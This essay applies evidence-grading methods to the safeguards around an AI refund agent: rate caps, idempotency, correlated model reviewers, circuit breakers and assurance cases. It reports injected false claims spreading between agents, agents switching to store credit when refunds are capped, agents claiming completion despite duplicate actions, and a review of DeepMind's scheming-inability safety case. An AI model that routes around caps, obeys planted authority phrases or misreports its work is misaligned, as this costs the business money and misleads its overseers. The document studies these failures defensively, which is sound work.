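A rate limit doesn't have to recognise a mistake. If ordinary code allows at most ten refunds a minute and at most £50 for each, the shop can lose no more than £500 a minute, whether the cause is a false email, a misreading, a stolen key or a bug. In general,

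maximum loss = refunds allowed per minute × maximum refund × minutes until someone stops the agent.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for both agents and microservices. The last term deserves the most attention, because wrong refunds raise no alarm. Over an eight-hour night, £500 a minute comes to £240,000. The 200 wrong refunds, spread over the same night, average fewer than one every two minutes, so a limit of ten a minute would never take effect.

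A limit set to protect the payment service from overload is therefore likely to be far too loose to protect the shop's money. If the shop normally pays about 40 refunds a day, a second limit of 60 a day would cap the loss at £3,000 a day. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* similarly gives each agent and session separate budgets for tool calls, changes within a period, and spending.

The guarantee holds only under conditions that an engineer can check. All copies of the agent must share one counter, because five copies with separate limits could together pay out £2,500 a minute. Every tool that gives away something of value must also count towards the limit. Otherwise an agent that has used up its refunds may offer store credit instead, much as agents look for another route when a permission system refuses a call.

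A cap also delays or blocks refunds that the shop owes. Someone who sends 60 convincing false claims early in the morning can use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting. The shop then has to send further claims to a person, which adds a cost, though less than £240,000.

### Retries

When a refund call times out, the application can't tell whether the payment service never received the request or sent the money but its reply was lost. Retrying is safe only if the action is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. Marking an order as refunded is idempotent, but sending £50 is not. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, leaving it to underlying specifications and client implementers, who may overlook it.

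The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. The payment service stores each key and carries out the request with that key at most once. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents with and without such keys in 25,930 runs, using nine models and six simulated services, including billing and email. The tests introduced faults such as lost replies, and a record of every completed action showed whether the agent had done something twice.

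How often agents duplicated an action depended on the fault. If the service had acted but its reply was lost, the strongest models checked the records before trying again and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. If the original request was still on its way, a check found nothing, so the agent could try again and both requests would eventually take effect. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs, and in 74% of runs where the network itself delivered a request twice.

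A better model can't fully solve the problem of delayed requests. Li compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one where the request is lost and one where it will arrive later. An agent that always finishes the task when the request is lost must resend it, so it will also create a duplicate when the request is delayed long enough. Waiting helps only if the agent has a reliable upper limit on the delay. When every service accepted idempotency keys, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. Agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so their reports were a poor way to detect duplicates.

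The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again. A conventional program resends the same request, but an agent writes a new one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a rounded time. If the shop's refund tool also asked for a reason, the agent might write "parcel lost" the first time and "customer did not receive parcel" the second. The different wording would produce a different key, and the customer would get £100. The same would happen if the second attempt fell into the next time period.

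The shop can avoid this by having ordinary code build the key from the order number and the word "refund", which don't depend on the agent's phrasing. This does the same job as the refund microservice's check that the shop has not already refunded the order. It also blocks a legitimate second refund on one order, which a person would then have to approve. Even perfect idempotency only prevents the second payment, so the shop would still pay the first £50 if the customer wasn't owed it.

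### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Henderson and Nagpal recommend "four-eyes approval" for critical decisions, in which a second agent must verify an action before it happens. If two reviewers each miss 10% of wrong refunds, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of them.

Independence is a strong assumption. Let p be the proportion of wrong refunds that each reviewer misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same refunds. Then

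probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 10% and ρ = 0.6, the chance that both reviewers miss a wrong refund is 1% + 5.4% = 6.4%. About 13 of the 200 wrong refunds would get past both, instead of the two expected if their errors were independent. The second reviewer would catch only about a third of what the first one missed, and the shop had hoped for nine-tenths when it paid for the second review.

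Researchers have measured correlations close to 0.6 between the errors of some leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, the formula gives a similar figure, about 7.4 times, for two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time.

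Hossain and colleagues tested six leading models and found that errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Ten judges built from five smaller models had less correlated errors, at 0.21, but were right only 63% of the time.

A smaller model can be slightly better than a second leading model at catching a leading model's errors, even though it makes more errors itself, because the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. The average error rates were 11% for the leading models and 34% for the smaller ones that compared answers directly. At those rates, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of pairs, while a leading model and a smaller one would both be wrong on about 4.8%. But the smaller model would also object to many correct decisions, and somebody would have to settle those disagreements.

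Larger panels have the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is useful but far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

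Studies of questions with clearer answers support the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, so better reviewers may also be less independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

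None of these studies measured decisions about refunds, so the shop can't assume its own correlation is 0.56. It might be lower for honest mistakes and higher when a customer has written an email to deceive a model, because both reviewers read the same email.

Microservices have a version of this problem. Running three copies of the refund service protects the shop if a machine breaks down, but not against a bug, because all three copies contain it. Protection from a shared fault requires a component that works differently. For a lost parcel, that component is a few lines of code that check the carrier's record and never read the email. If the record is wrong for 2% of parcels, and those errors are independent of the model's, only 0.2% of wrong refunds will get past both the model and the code. *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly sends a claim to be checked against evidence when a panel of models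 accepts it but the risk of a shared mistake is high.

### How errors spread between agents

A second agent can also pass on a mistake. Xie and colleagues planted one false statement, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the first agent in a team. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, every agent eventually repeated the statement or relied on it, even in some teams that included a reviewer or a quality-assurance role.

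In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, a false statement planted in the central agent reached the whole team, but one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An organization with a limited budget for checking should therefore start with the central agent.

These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the notice was in the agents' standing instructions, which agents are supposed to trust. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a plain false claim through ordinary messages, it seldom corrupted the final result. Once they added a phrase such as "per company policy", the claim corrupted the result 85% to 100% of the time in every framework but one. An invented instruction such as "Finance approved mass refunds" sounds similarly authoritative.

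They also tested a defence that breaks each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back for correction. At its strictest setting, it kept the false claim out of the final result in 94% of runs. When they kept the detection but removed its ability to block messages or send them back, the false claim was kept out in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all.

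*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Agents working separately, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not counts of wrong answers. The separate agents failed 63.0% of their tasks and a single agent failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. In the paper's statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success. Teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, so checking helped, but by much less than the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

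Errors can also shrink as they pass along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent revised the previous answers. Over three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the agents removed some true statements along with the false ones. The two sets of results are compatible, because an agent asked to improve an answer has more reason to question it than an agent expected to obey a notice from its manager. Before relying on a second agent, the shop would need to find out whether its own agents tend to question what they receive or obey it.

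### Breakers that count refunds

A circuit breaker doesn't have to count failed calls. It could open when refunds are unusually frequent, when an agent spends its budget, or when too many refunded parcels turn out to have arrived. A breaker of this kind would have stopped the 200 wrong refunds. But its reliability depends on how well the chosen measure distinguishes days when the agent is working correctly from days when it isn't, and the track record of breakers that count time-outs provides no evidence about that.

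Suppose refunds arrive independently, at an average of 40 a day, and the breaker opens at the 60th. If the agent makes no errors, the breaker would open by mistake about once every 17 months. If the agent pays 200 wrong refunds in a night, the breaker limits the loss to £3,000. But if the agent pays ten wrong refunds a day, the average rises only to 50, and the breaker has about a 9% chance of opening each day. It would take 11 days on average to open, and the shop would lose about £5,500 in that time. Real refunds come in clusters, for example after a storm delays a thousand parcels, so mistaken openings would be more common than this calculation suggests.

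The shop would do better with a more specific measure, such as the number of refunds for parcels that the carrier records as delivered. That number should be close to zero on a normal day, so ten would stand out. If the carrier's record is available when the customer writes, the shop should check it before paying and won't need the breaker for those cases. The breaker is most useful when the record arrives later. A person should decide when to close the breaker again, since the agent could make a few successful payments without having recovered.

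*Maat* (2026), a system that checks what agents pass to each other against fixed rules, provides some relevant evidence. In tests, its circuit breaker never opened on a healthy process and always opened on one designed to fail persistently, cutting the cost of running the failing process by about 37%. These were the two easiest cases, however, and the paper describes its results as targeted tests of the mechanism. It also describes the approach as less compelling when a failure is purely one of meaning and no fixed rule can detect it.

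To test a breaker triggered by refund volume, the shop could replay a year of its records, including Christmas and any postal strikes, and add wrong refunds at rates from two a day to 200 a night. For each threshold, it would record how often the breaker opened by mistake, how much money went out before it opened correctly, and how many honest customers had to wait. It should also test a plain daily cap on the same records, since a cap is cheaper to build and needs no timer or trial payments. The shop would have no reason to prefer the breaker if it lost as much money and delayed as many customers as the cap.

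## How to state what borrowed evidence does and does not support

A circuit breaker that counts failed calls can contain an outage in the shop's payment service, but it won't stop 200 wrong refunds if the calls succeed. Advice such as "use circuit breakers to stop cascading failures between agents" doesn't distinguish the two cases. Doctors, economists and safety engineers also have to act on evidence from other settings, and they have developed ways to state how far that evidence applies.

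### Four ways a study can miss the question

Medical panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they are of a treatment's effect. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* lists GRADE's four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. The rating starts at high, and the panel lowers it for bias, inconsistent or imprecise results, missing publications, or indirectness. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the panel's question and the best available evidence. The question specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. Any of these can differ from what researchers studied, and each has a counterpart in security.

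| Element | A mismatch in medicine | Counterpart in security | A mismatch for the shop's breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the study, children in the clinic | The systems that the control governs, and their attackers | Fixed code in the old system, a model's choices in the new one |
| Intervention | An older glucose monitor in the study, a newer one in use | The control as someone built and configured it | A counter of failed calls in the old system, a check on meaning in the new one |
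| Comparison | A new drug against an inferior older one | Whatever would protect the system otherwise | No protection in the old system, a daily refund cap in the shop |
| Outcome | The area of a heart valve, when patients care about symptoms | The harm that someone counted | Outages, when the shop fears wrong refunds |

The panel lowers the rating by one level, or occasionally two, only if it judges that a mismatch would probably change the size of the effect. Guyatt and colleagues say that differences in age or ethnic background usually don't justify a lower rating, because treatments seldom have very different relative effects in different groups of patients. Nobody has comparable experience with agents. In tests by Niu and colleagues, the same hardened platform greatly reduced successful attacks on one model and barely affected another.

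Panels most often lower a rating by two levels when researchers measured a surrogate, an outcome that stands in for the one that matters. For patients with kidney failure, measures of calcium and phosphate metabolism are a very indirect guide to broken bones, so a panel might lower the rating by two levels. Bone density is a better guide, so the panel might lower it by only one. For the shop, the number of calls that a breaker blocks is a very indirect guide, like the phosphate measure. A count of wrong refunds in a test with dummy payments is a more direct guide to the financial losses the shop wants to prevent.

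When a drug is used for a new illness, evidence about its harms often carries over better than evidence about its benefits, because its side effects tend to be similar. The same is probably true of many security controls. An expired certificate will stop an agent's refunds just as it stops a microservice's, so experience with microservices is a good guide to the outages mutual TLS will cause for the shop, even where its benefits are in doubt.

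Panels must also decide whether they are asking about the effect of recommending a treatment or of receiving it. In a trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden, an invitation to a colonoscopy reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, but many of those invited never went. An analysis of the Norwegian participants put the reduction at 45% for people who did go. Similarly, a company may require multi-factor authentication but leave some accounts without it, so the effect of the requirement may differ from the effect of the authentication itself.

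GRADE suits measured effects better than deductions. A panel would be wrong to rate the case for short-lived certificates "very low" for lack of trials, because that case follows from how certificates work.

### When a result travels

In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright (2012) separates three claims that people often confuse: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial can establish only that the policy worked where researchers tried it.

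A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu supplied extra food for children and taught mothers how to feed them. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed at least half of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Bangladesh copied the programme. Six years later, Save the Children found as much malnutrition in areas with the programme as in areas without it, although mothers in the programme had learned more about feeding their children.

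Families in Bangladesh often gave the child the programme's food instead of the usual meal, and gave the usual meal to someone else. Men did the shopping in rural areas, and in many households the mother-in-law ran the kitchen. The programme had taught mothers in both places, but in Bangladesh the mother often did not decide what the child ate.

Cartwright concludes that a result from one setting will hold in another only if four conditions are met: the same causal principle operates in both, the supporting factors it needs are present, things with the same name play the same role, and every link between cause and effect holds. The nutrition programme failed mainly because it didn't meet the third condition, and the same is true of the shop's circuit breaker. A successful payment is nearly always correct when the refund microservice makes it, but may be a mistake when the agent does.

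Cartwright adds that very different things can sometimes play the same role. A bank's daily limit on cash withdrawals has little in common with a circuit breaker, but it caps the loss from a theft even if the bank doesn't detect the thief. The shop might learn more from banks' experience with these limits than from any study of circuit breakers in microservices.

### Testing only the link in doubt

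The philosopher Daniel Steel examined the same problem in biology and social science in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Sean Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, starts with what Steel calls simple induction, which means assuming that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. People who know little about the new setting know few such reasons, so their ignorance makes the borrowing look safer. They could study the new setting until they were sure it was similar, but by then they might not need the old result, a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle.

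Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the system they can study, then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference would matter. For example, aflatoxins, poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes it, and feeding people aflatoxins would have been unethical. So researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process aflatoxins. Mice detoxify them very effectively at a late stage, while rats and humans don't, so rats were the better guide to the effect on humans.

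In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) explains that Steel compares bottlenecks, stages near the outcome that every effect has to pass through. The circuit breaker's counter of failed calls is an obvious bottleneck, because it has to rise before the breaker can open.

The shop can therefore send 20 wrong refunds through a copy of its system, using dummy payments, and watch the counter. If the counter stays at zero, even excellent evidence from microservices doesn't support using the breaker against such refunds. If it rises, the shop can rely on that evidence for the later steps instead of testing them itself, because the same component opens and blocks calls in the same way.

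Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method can do as much for economists. The method helps explain an effect that has already appeared in the target population, such as liver cancer, but economists usually want to predict the effect of a policy that nobody there has tried. Engineers have an advantage because they can build a copy of the shop and make the agent fail in it. But the copy can't include next year's attackers, so Khosrowi's doubt still applies to predictions about attacks.

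### When the mix of failures changes

Suppose the shop finds that some of the agent's failures show up as errors while others look like normal payments. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formula for adjusting a result when two settings contain different mixes of cases. Their example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result may not apply to them, but the result for each age group might. To predict the effect in New York, researchers weight each group's result by that group's share of New York's population:

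P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over z.

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. P refers to the original setting and P\* to the new one. The expression do(x) means that someone applies the treatment, rather than researchers observing who received it.

For the shop, x is installing the breaker, y is stopping a failure, and z is whether the failure shows as an error or looks normal. The following figures are invented. In microservices, the breaker stops 95% of failures that show as errors. It stops 5% of those that look normal, because it sometimes happens to be open for another reason. If 90% of failures in microservices show as errors, the breaker stops

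0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of them.

If only 30% of the agent's failures show as errors, it stops

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 32%.

The breaker is identical in both cases, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the 86%.

The calculation assumes that the effect within each class is unchanged, but this is often in doubt. Pearl and Bareinboim show how the assumption can fail when people are grouped by language skill instead of age. Language skill varies with age but doesn't influence the treatment's effect, so New Yorkers may respond differently from people in Los Angeles with the same skill because they may be older. An error code can mislead in the same way. A microservice's error code often means that the service behind it has stopped working, but an agent's tool may return the same code because the model wrote a malformed order number. When the breaker opens, the agent may offer store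 credit instead. If the breaker stopped only 60% of the agent's visible failures for this reason, the overall figure would fall from 32% to about 22%.

The mix is also hard to measure, because few of the failures that look normal reach the incident log. Suppose the agent fails 1,000 times and 700 of the failures look normal, but staff discover only 70 of those 700. The log then contains 300 visible failures and 70 that looked normal, and a shop that put this mix into the formula would expect the breaker to stop 78% of failures instead of 32%. Checking a random sample of completed refunds would give a better estimate.

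The money the breaker saves may be a better measure than the 32%. A refund call that fails pays out nothing, while each hidden failure, a wrong refund that looks normal, costs £50. The 700 hidden failures cost £35,000, and the breaker would save £1,750 of that, or 5%.

Khosrowi points out that settings can differ in how common each kind of case is, how strongly a cause acts, and whether the causal path exists. Reweighting corrects only for the first difference. The formula is still useful because, to use it, the shop must estimate the mix of cases and commit to an assumption.

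Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Threats are reasons why a result might not carry over, and mentioning them makes a writer look prudent. Stating a licensing assumption, a condition under which the result would carry over, invites criticism. Much of the caution in the agent guidance consists of threats, such as the warning that agents may behave unexpectedly. An example of a licensing assumption is "The breaker helps if the agent's mistakes appear as failed calls", which an engineer could check in an afternoon.

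### Recorded reasons for doubt

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety or security claim to its evidence and assumptions. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a stricter version, in which its writers must systematically search for reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and record how they answered them.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the main parts of an assurance case. For the shop, the claim might be that a breaker limits losses from the agent's mistakes to £1,000 a day, and the evidence might be a year of microservice outages that breakers contained. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim depends on a side claim that the agent's mistakes appear as failed calls. One defeater, or reason to doubt the argument, is that a call issuing a wrong refund still succeeds.

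According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), anyone making a safety case must refute each defeater, mitigate it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. If a serious doubt remains, the case has failed. The shop can't refute its defeater, but it could add a daily cap on refunds and restate the claim to match.

Assurance cases have recently come into use for advanced AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests had shown Gemini lacked them.

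Part of this argument borrowed evidence about human employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human to cause it. DeepMind labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither and described the reasoning as an intuitive analogy. They also found counterexamples, including one from 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million without any stealth. They added that AI systems can act faster than employees, and that many copies may make the same mistake at once.

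The reviewers rated DeepMind's test results as moderate support for the claim that the model lacked exceptional stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but as only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. A single rating would have hidden this difference. The reviewers also asked for a statement of what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, since DeepMind would keep trying to improve some of the abilities it said the model lacked.

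*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case and lists each defeater with its status and a rating. One defeater, the possibility that AI may act faster than oversight can respond, is marked as acknowledged and unresolved, and is rated high. Unresolved defeaters don't necessarily defeat the new case, because it also relies on other safeguards. Similarly, the breaker's inability to detect wrong refunds would defeat the shop's case if the shop had no other protection, but would be less serious if a daily cap already limited the loss.

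Test results also need a stated scope. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses "secure" on its own to cover only the attack in that test case, and states the scope of any broader verdict. Small details can change that scope. For example, when a user approves one use of a tool, an injected instruction may use up the approval before the user's own request does. Approving the exact call prevents this and supports a broader verdict under stated conditions.

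### A five-sentence letter and 608 citations

In 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter about addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients. About a third of them had received opioids, and the letter reported that addiction was rare. Becker's editorial in the *BMJ* describes how the letter helped to mislead American medicine. Leung and colleagues later traced all 608 articles that had cited it up to March 2017. Inverse reports that 439 of them used the letter to support the safety of prescribing opioids. The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 didn't mention that the patients were in hospital, and that citations rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995.

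The omission mattered because a patient given a drug on a hospital ward is in a very different position from one who takes it at home for months. In GRADE's terms, both the population and the intervention had changed. Inverse repeated the error in its report on the count, summarising the letter as a finding about patients with chronic pain.

Researchers could audit security guidance the same way. They would choose a source, such as Google's chapter on cascading failures, and collect every document on agents that cites it. Two people would independently record which claim each citation supports, whether the document names the kind of system the source covers, and whether it mentions a difference between that system and an agent. Agent guidance often recommends controls without citing anything, so the audit would also have to count those recommendations.

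The audit would measure how people use evidence, not whether the controls work. A document might cite Google's chapter carelessly and still give good advice. But if four in five documents, like the letter, didn't say what kind of system was studied, readers would have reason to distrust phrases like "proven in production".

### A record for each claim

A short record attached to each borrowed claim can combine these methods. Following GRADE, it states the system studied and the outcome measured. It lists the assumptions needed for the claim to transfer, drawn from Cartwright, Steel, and Pearl and Bareinboim, and the conditions for reviewing the claim, drawn from assurance cases. It also needs to include a sign that would reveal a silent failure.

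For the advice "use circuit breakers to stop cascading failures between agents", the shop's record might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A breaker that counts failed calls limits the harm when an agent goes wrong |
| System studied | Microservices running fixed code |
| Outcome measured | Whether outages spread, mostly from engineers' experience; nobody counted wrong payments |
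| Transfer assumptions | The agent's mistakes appear as failed calls; enough of them occur together to pass the threshold; the agent doesn't switch to another tool when the breaker opens |
| Tests on agents | With injected faults, a breaker that also used quality scores cut the average number of affected components from 3.8 to 0.4; no result for wrong refunds |
| Sign of silent failure | The breaker stays closed while the shop refunds parcels that the carrier recorded as delivered |
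| Review | After a change of model, tool or refund policy, after ten such refunds in a day, or after six months |

The "tests" entry specifies the kind of circuit breaker because a reader might otherwise take the result as evidence for the kind in the claim.

The record also helps with the wording of the advice. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives GRADE's standard phrases. A treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably" reduces it when certainty is moderate, and "may" reduce it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the effects are "very uncertain". The advice could then become:

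*Put a circuit breaker in front of each tool, because it probably reduces the spread of outages. It does not respond to wrong actions that the tool reports as successful, so limit those with a daily cap and check a sample against independent records.*

The word "probably" is a judgement. Replacing fixed code with an agent matters little when a tool stops answering, because the circuit breaker detects the same time-outs either way. But the older evidence is mostly engineers' experience, so a strict panel might prefer "may reduce". For wrong refunds, even "very uncertain" would be too generous, because it suggests that the breaker might catch them.

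### Advice before trials exist

Agencies can reasonably object that they have to advise now. Organisations already give agents access to mail and money, and those that wait for trials may suffer breaches. Medical panels face the same pressure. Guyatt and colleagues tell them to use indirect evidence when they have nothing better, because even very uncertain evidence is preferable to none. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, panels used results from critically ill patients who had similar lung problems but not covid. Doctors also repurposed hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, and Guyatt and colleagues call their enthusiasm misguided.

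A panel can also make a firm recommendation on uncertain evidence. The World Health Organization had recommended certain antibody treatments for covid because trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that they reduced deaths. When the omicron variant spread, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. Its panel had no trials in patients with omicron, but it judged the earlier trials to be now very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the antibodies. It could do so because it knew that the antibodies had to bind to one part of the virus, and that this part had changed. Similarly, an agency that had recorded what a circuit breaker needs to work would know which changes in agents should prompt it to revise its advice.

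Agencies may still worry that managers will treat any admission of uncertainty as permission to skip a control. Some managers will, which is a reason to state the strength of the recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. An agency can strongly recommend mutual TLS between agents because it costs little and is certain to encrypt the traffic, while stating that it won't show whether a refund is due. A manager who reads only the recommendation may think it also prevents wrong refunds and leave out the cap on them. Nobody has measured which misunderstanding is more common, but an inspector can at least find a skipped control.

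Anyone who already has reasons for their advice should have little extra work to do. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of medical recommendations labelled "expert opinion", which found that most of them relied on indirect evidence that the panels hadn't identified as such. Some of the unsourced controls in agent guidance may also rest on indirect evidence that their writers had in mind and would only need to write down.

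### Keeping the record from becoming paperwork

Records like these can easily become forms that people fill in and nobody uses. Barrett and colleagues warn against treating a safety case as a "compliance deliverable" instead of a way to understand a risk. Their review of one case took six people about four person-months in total. Few companies could put that much work into every line of a checklist.

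*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each reason for doubt. Its 16 criteria, derived from 46 papers, include who raised the doubt, where it applies, what risk remains and what should prompt another look. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor documentation lets companies game audits and project false confidence. A standard card makes omissions easier to spot, but a company could still fill the cards with doubts that are easy to answer. The paper demonstrates the cards in two case studies but leaves testing with users to future work, so nobody yet knows whether they improve decisions.

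The shop can save work by keeping full records only for controls whose failure could go unnoticed and cost a lot of money. The breaker needs a full record if the shop relies on it to catch wrong refunds. Certificate expiry needs only a line stating that every service checks the date. Staff should also be free to write "none known" under tests on agents, because people are more likely to invent a test if they have to name one.

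Someone other than the author should write down the sign of a silent failure, and the shop should occasionally stage that failure. For example, a tester could add ten refunds for delivered parcels to the live records, using dummy payments, without telling the staff who monitor those records. If nobody reports the refunds within a week, the shop knows it isn't checking its records for the sign and can fix that before a customer finds out.
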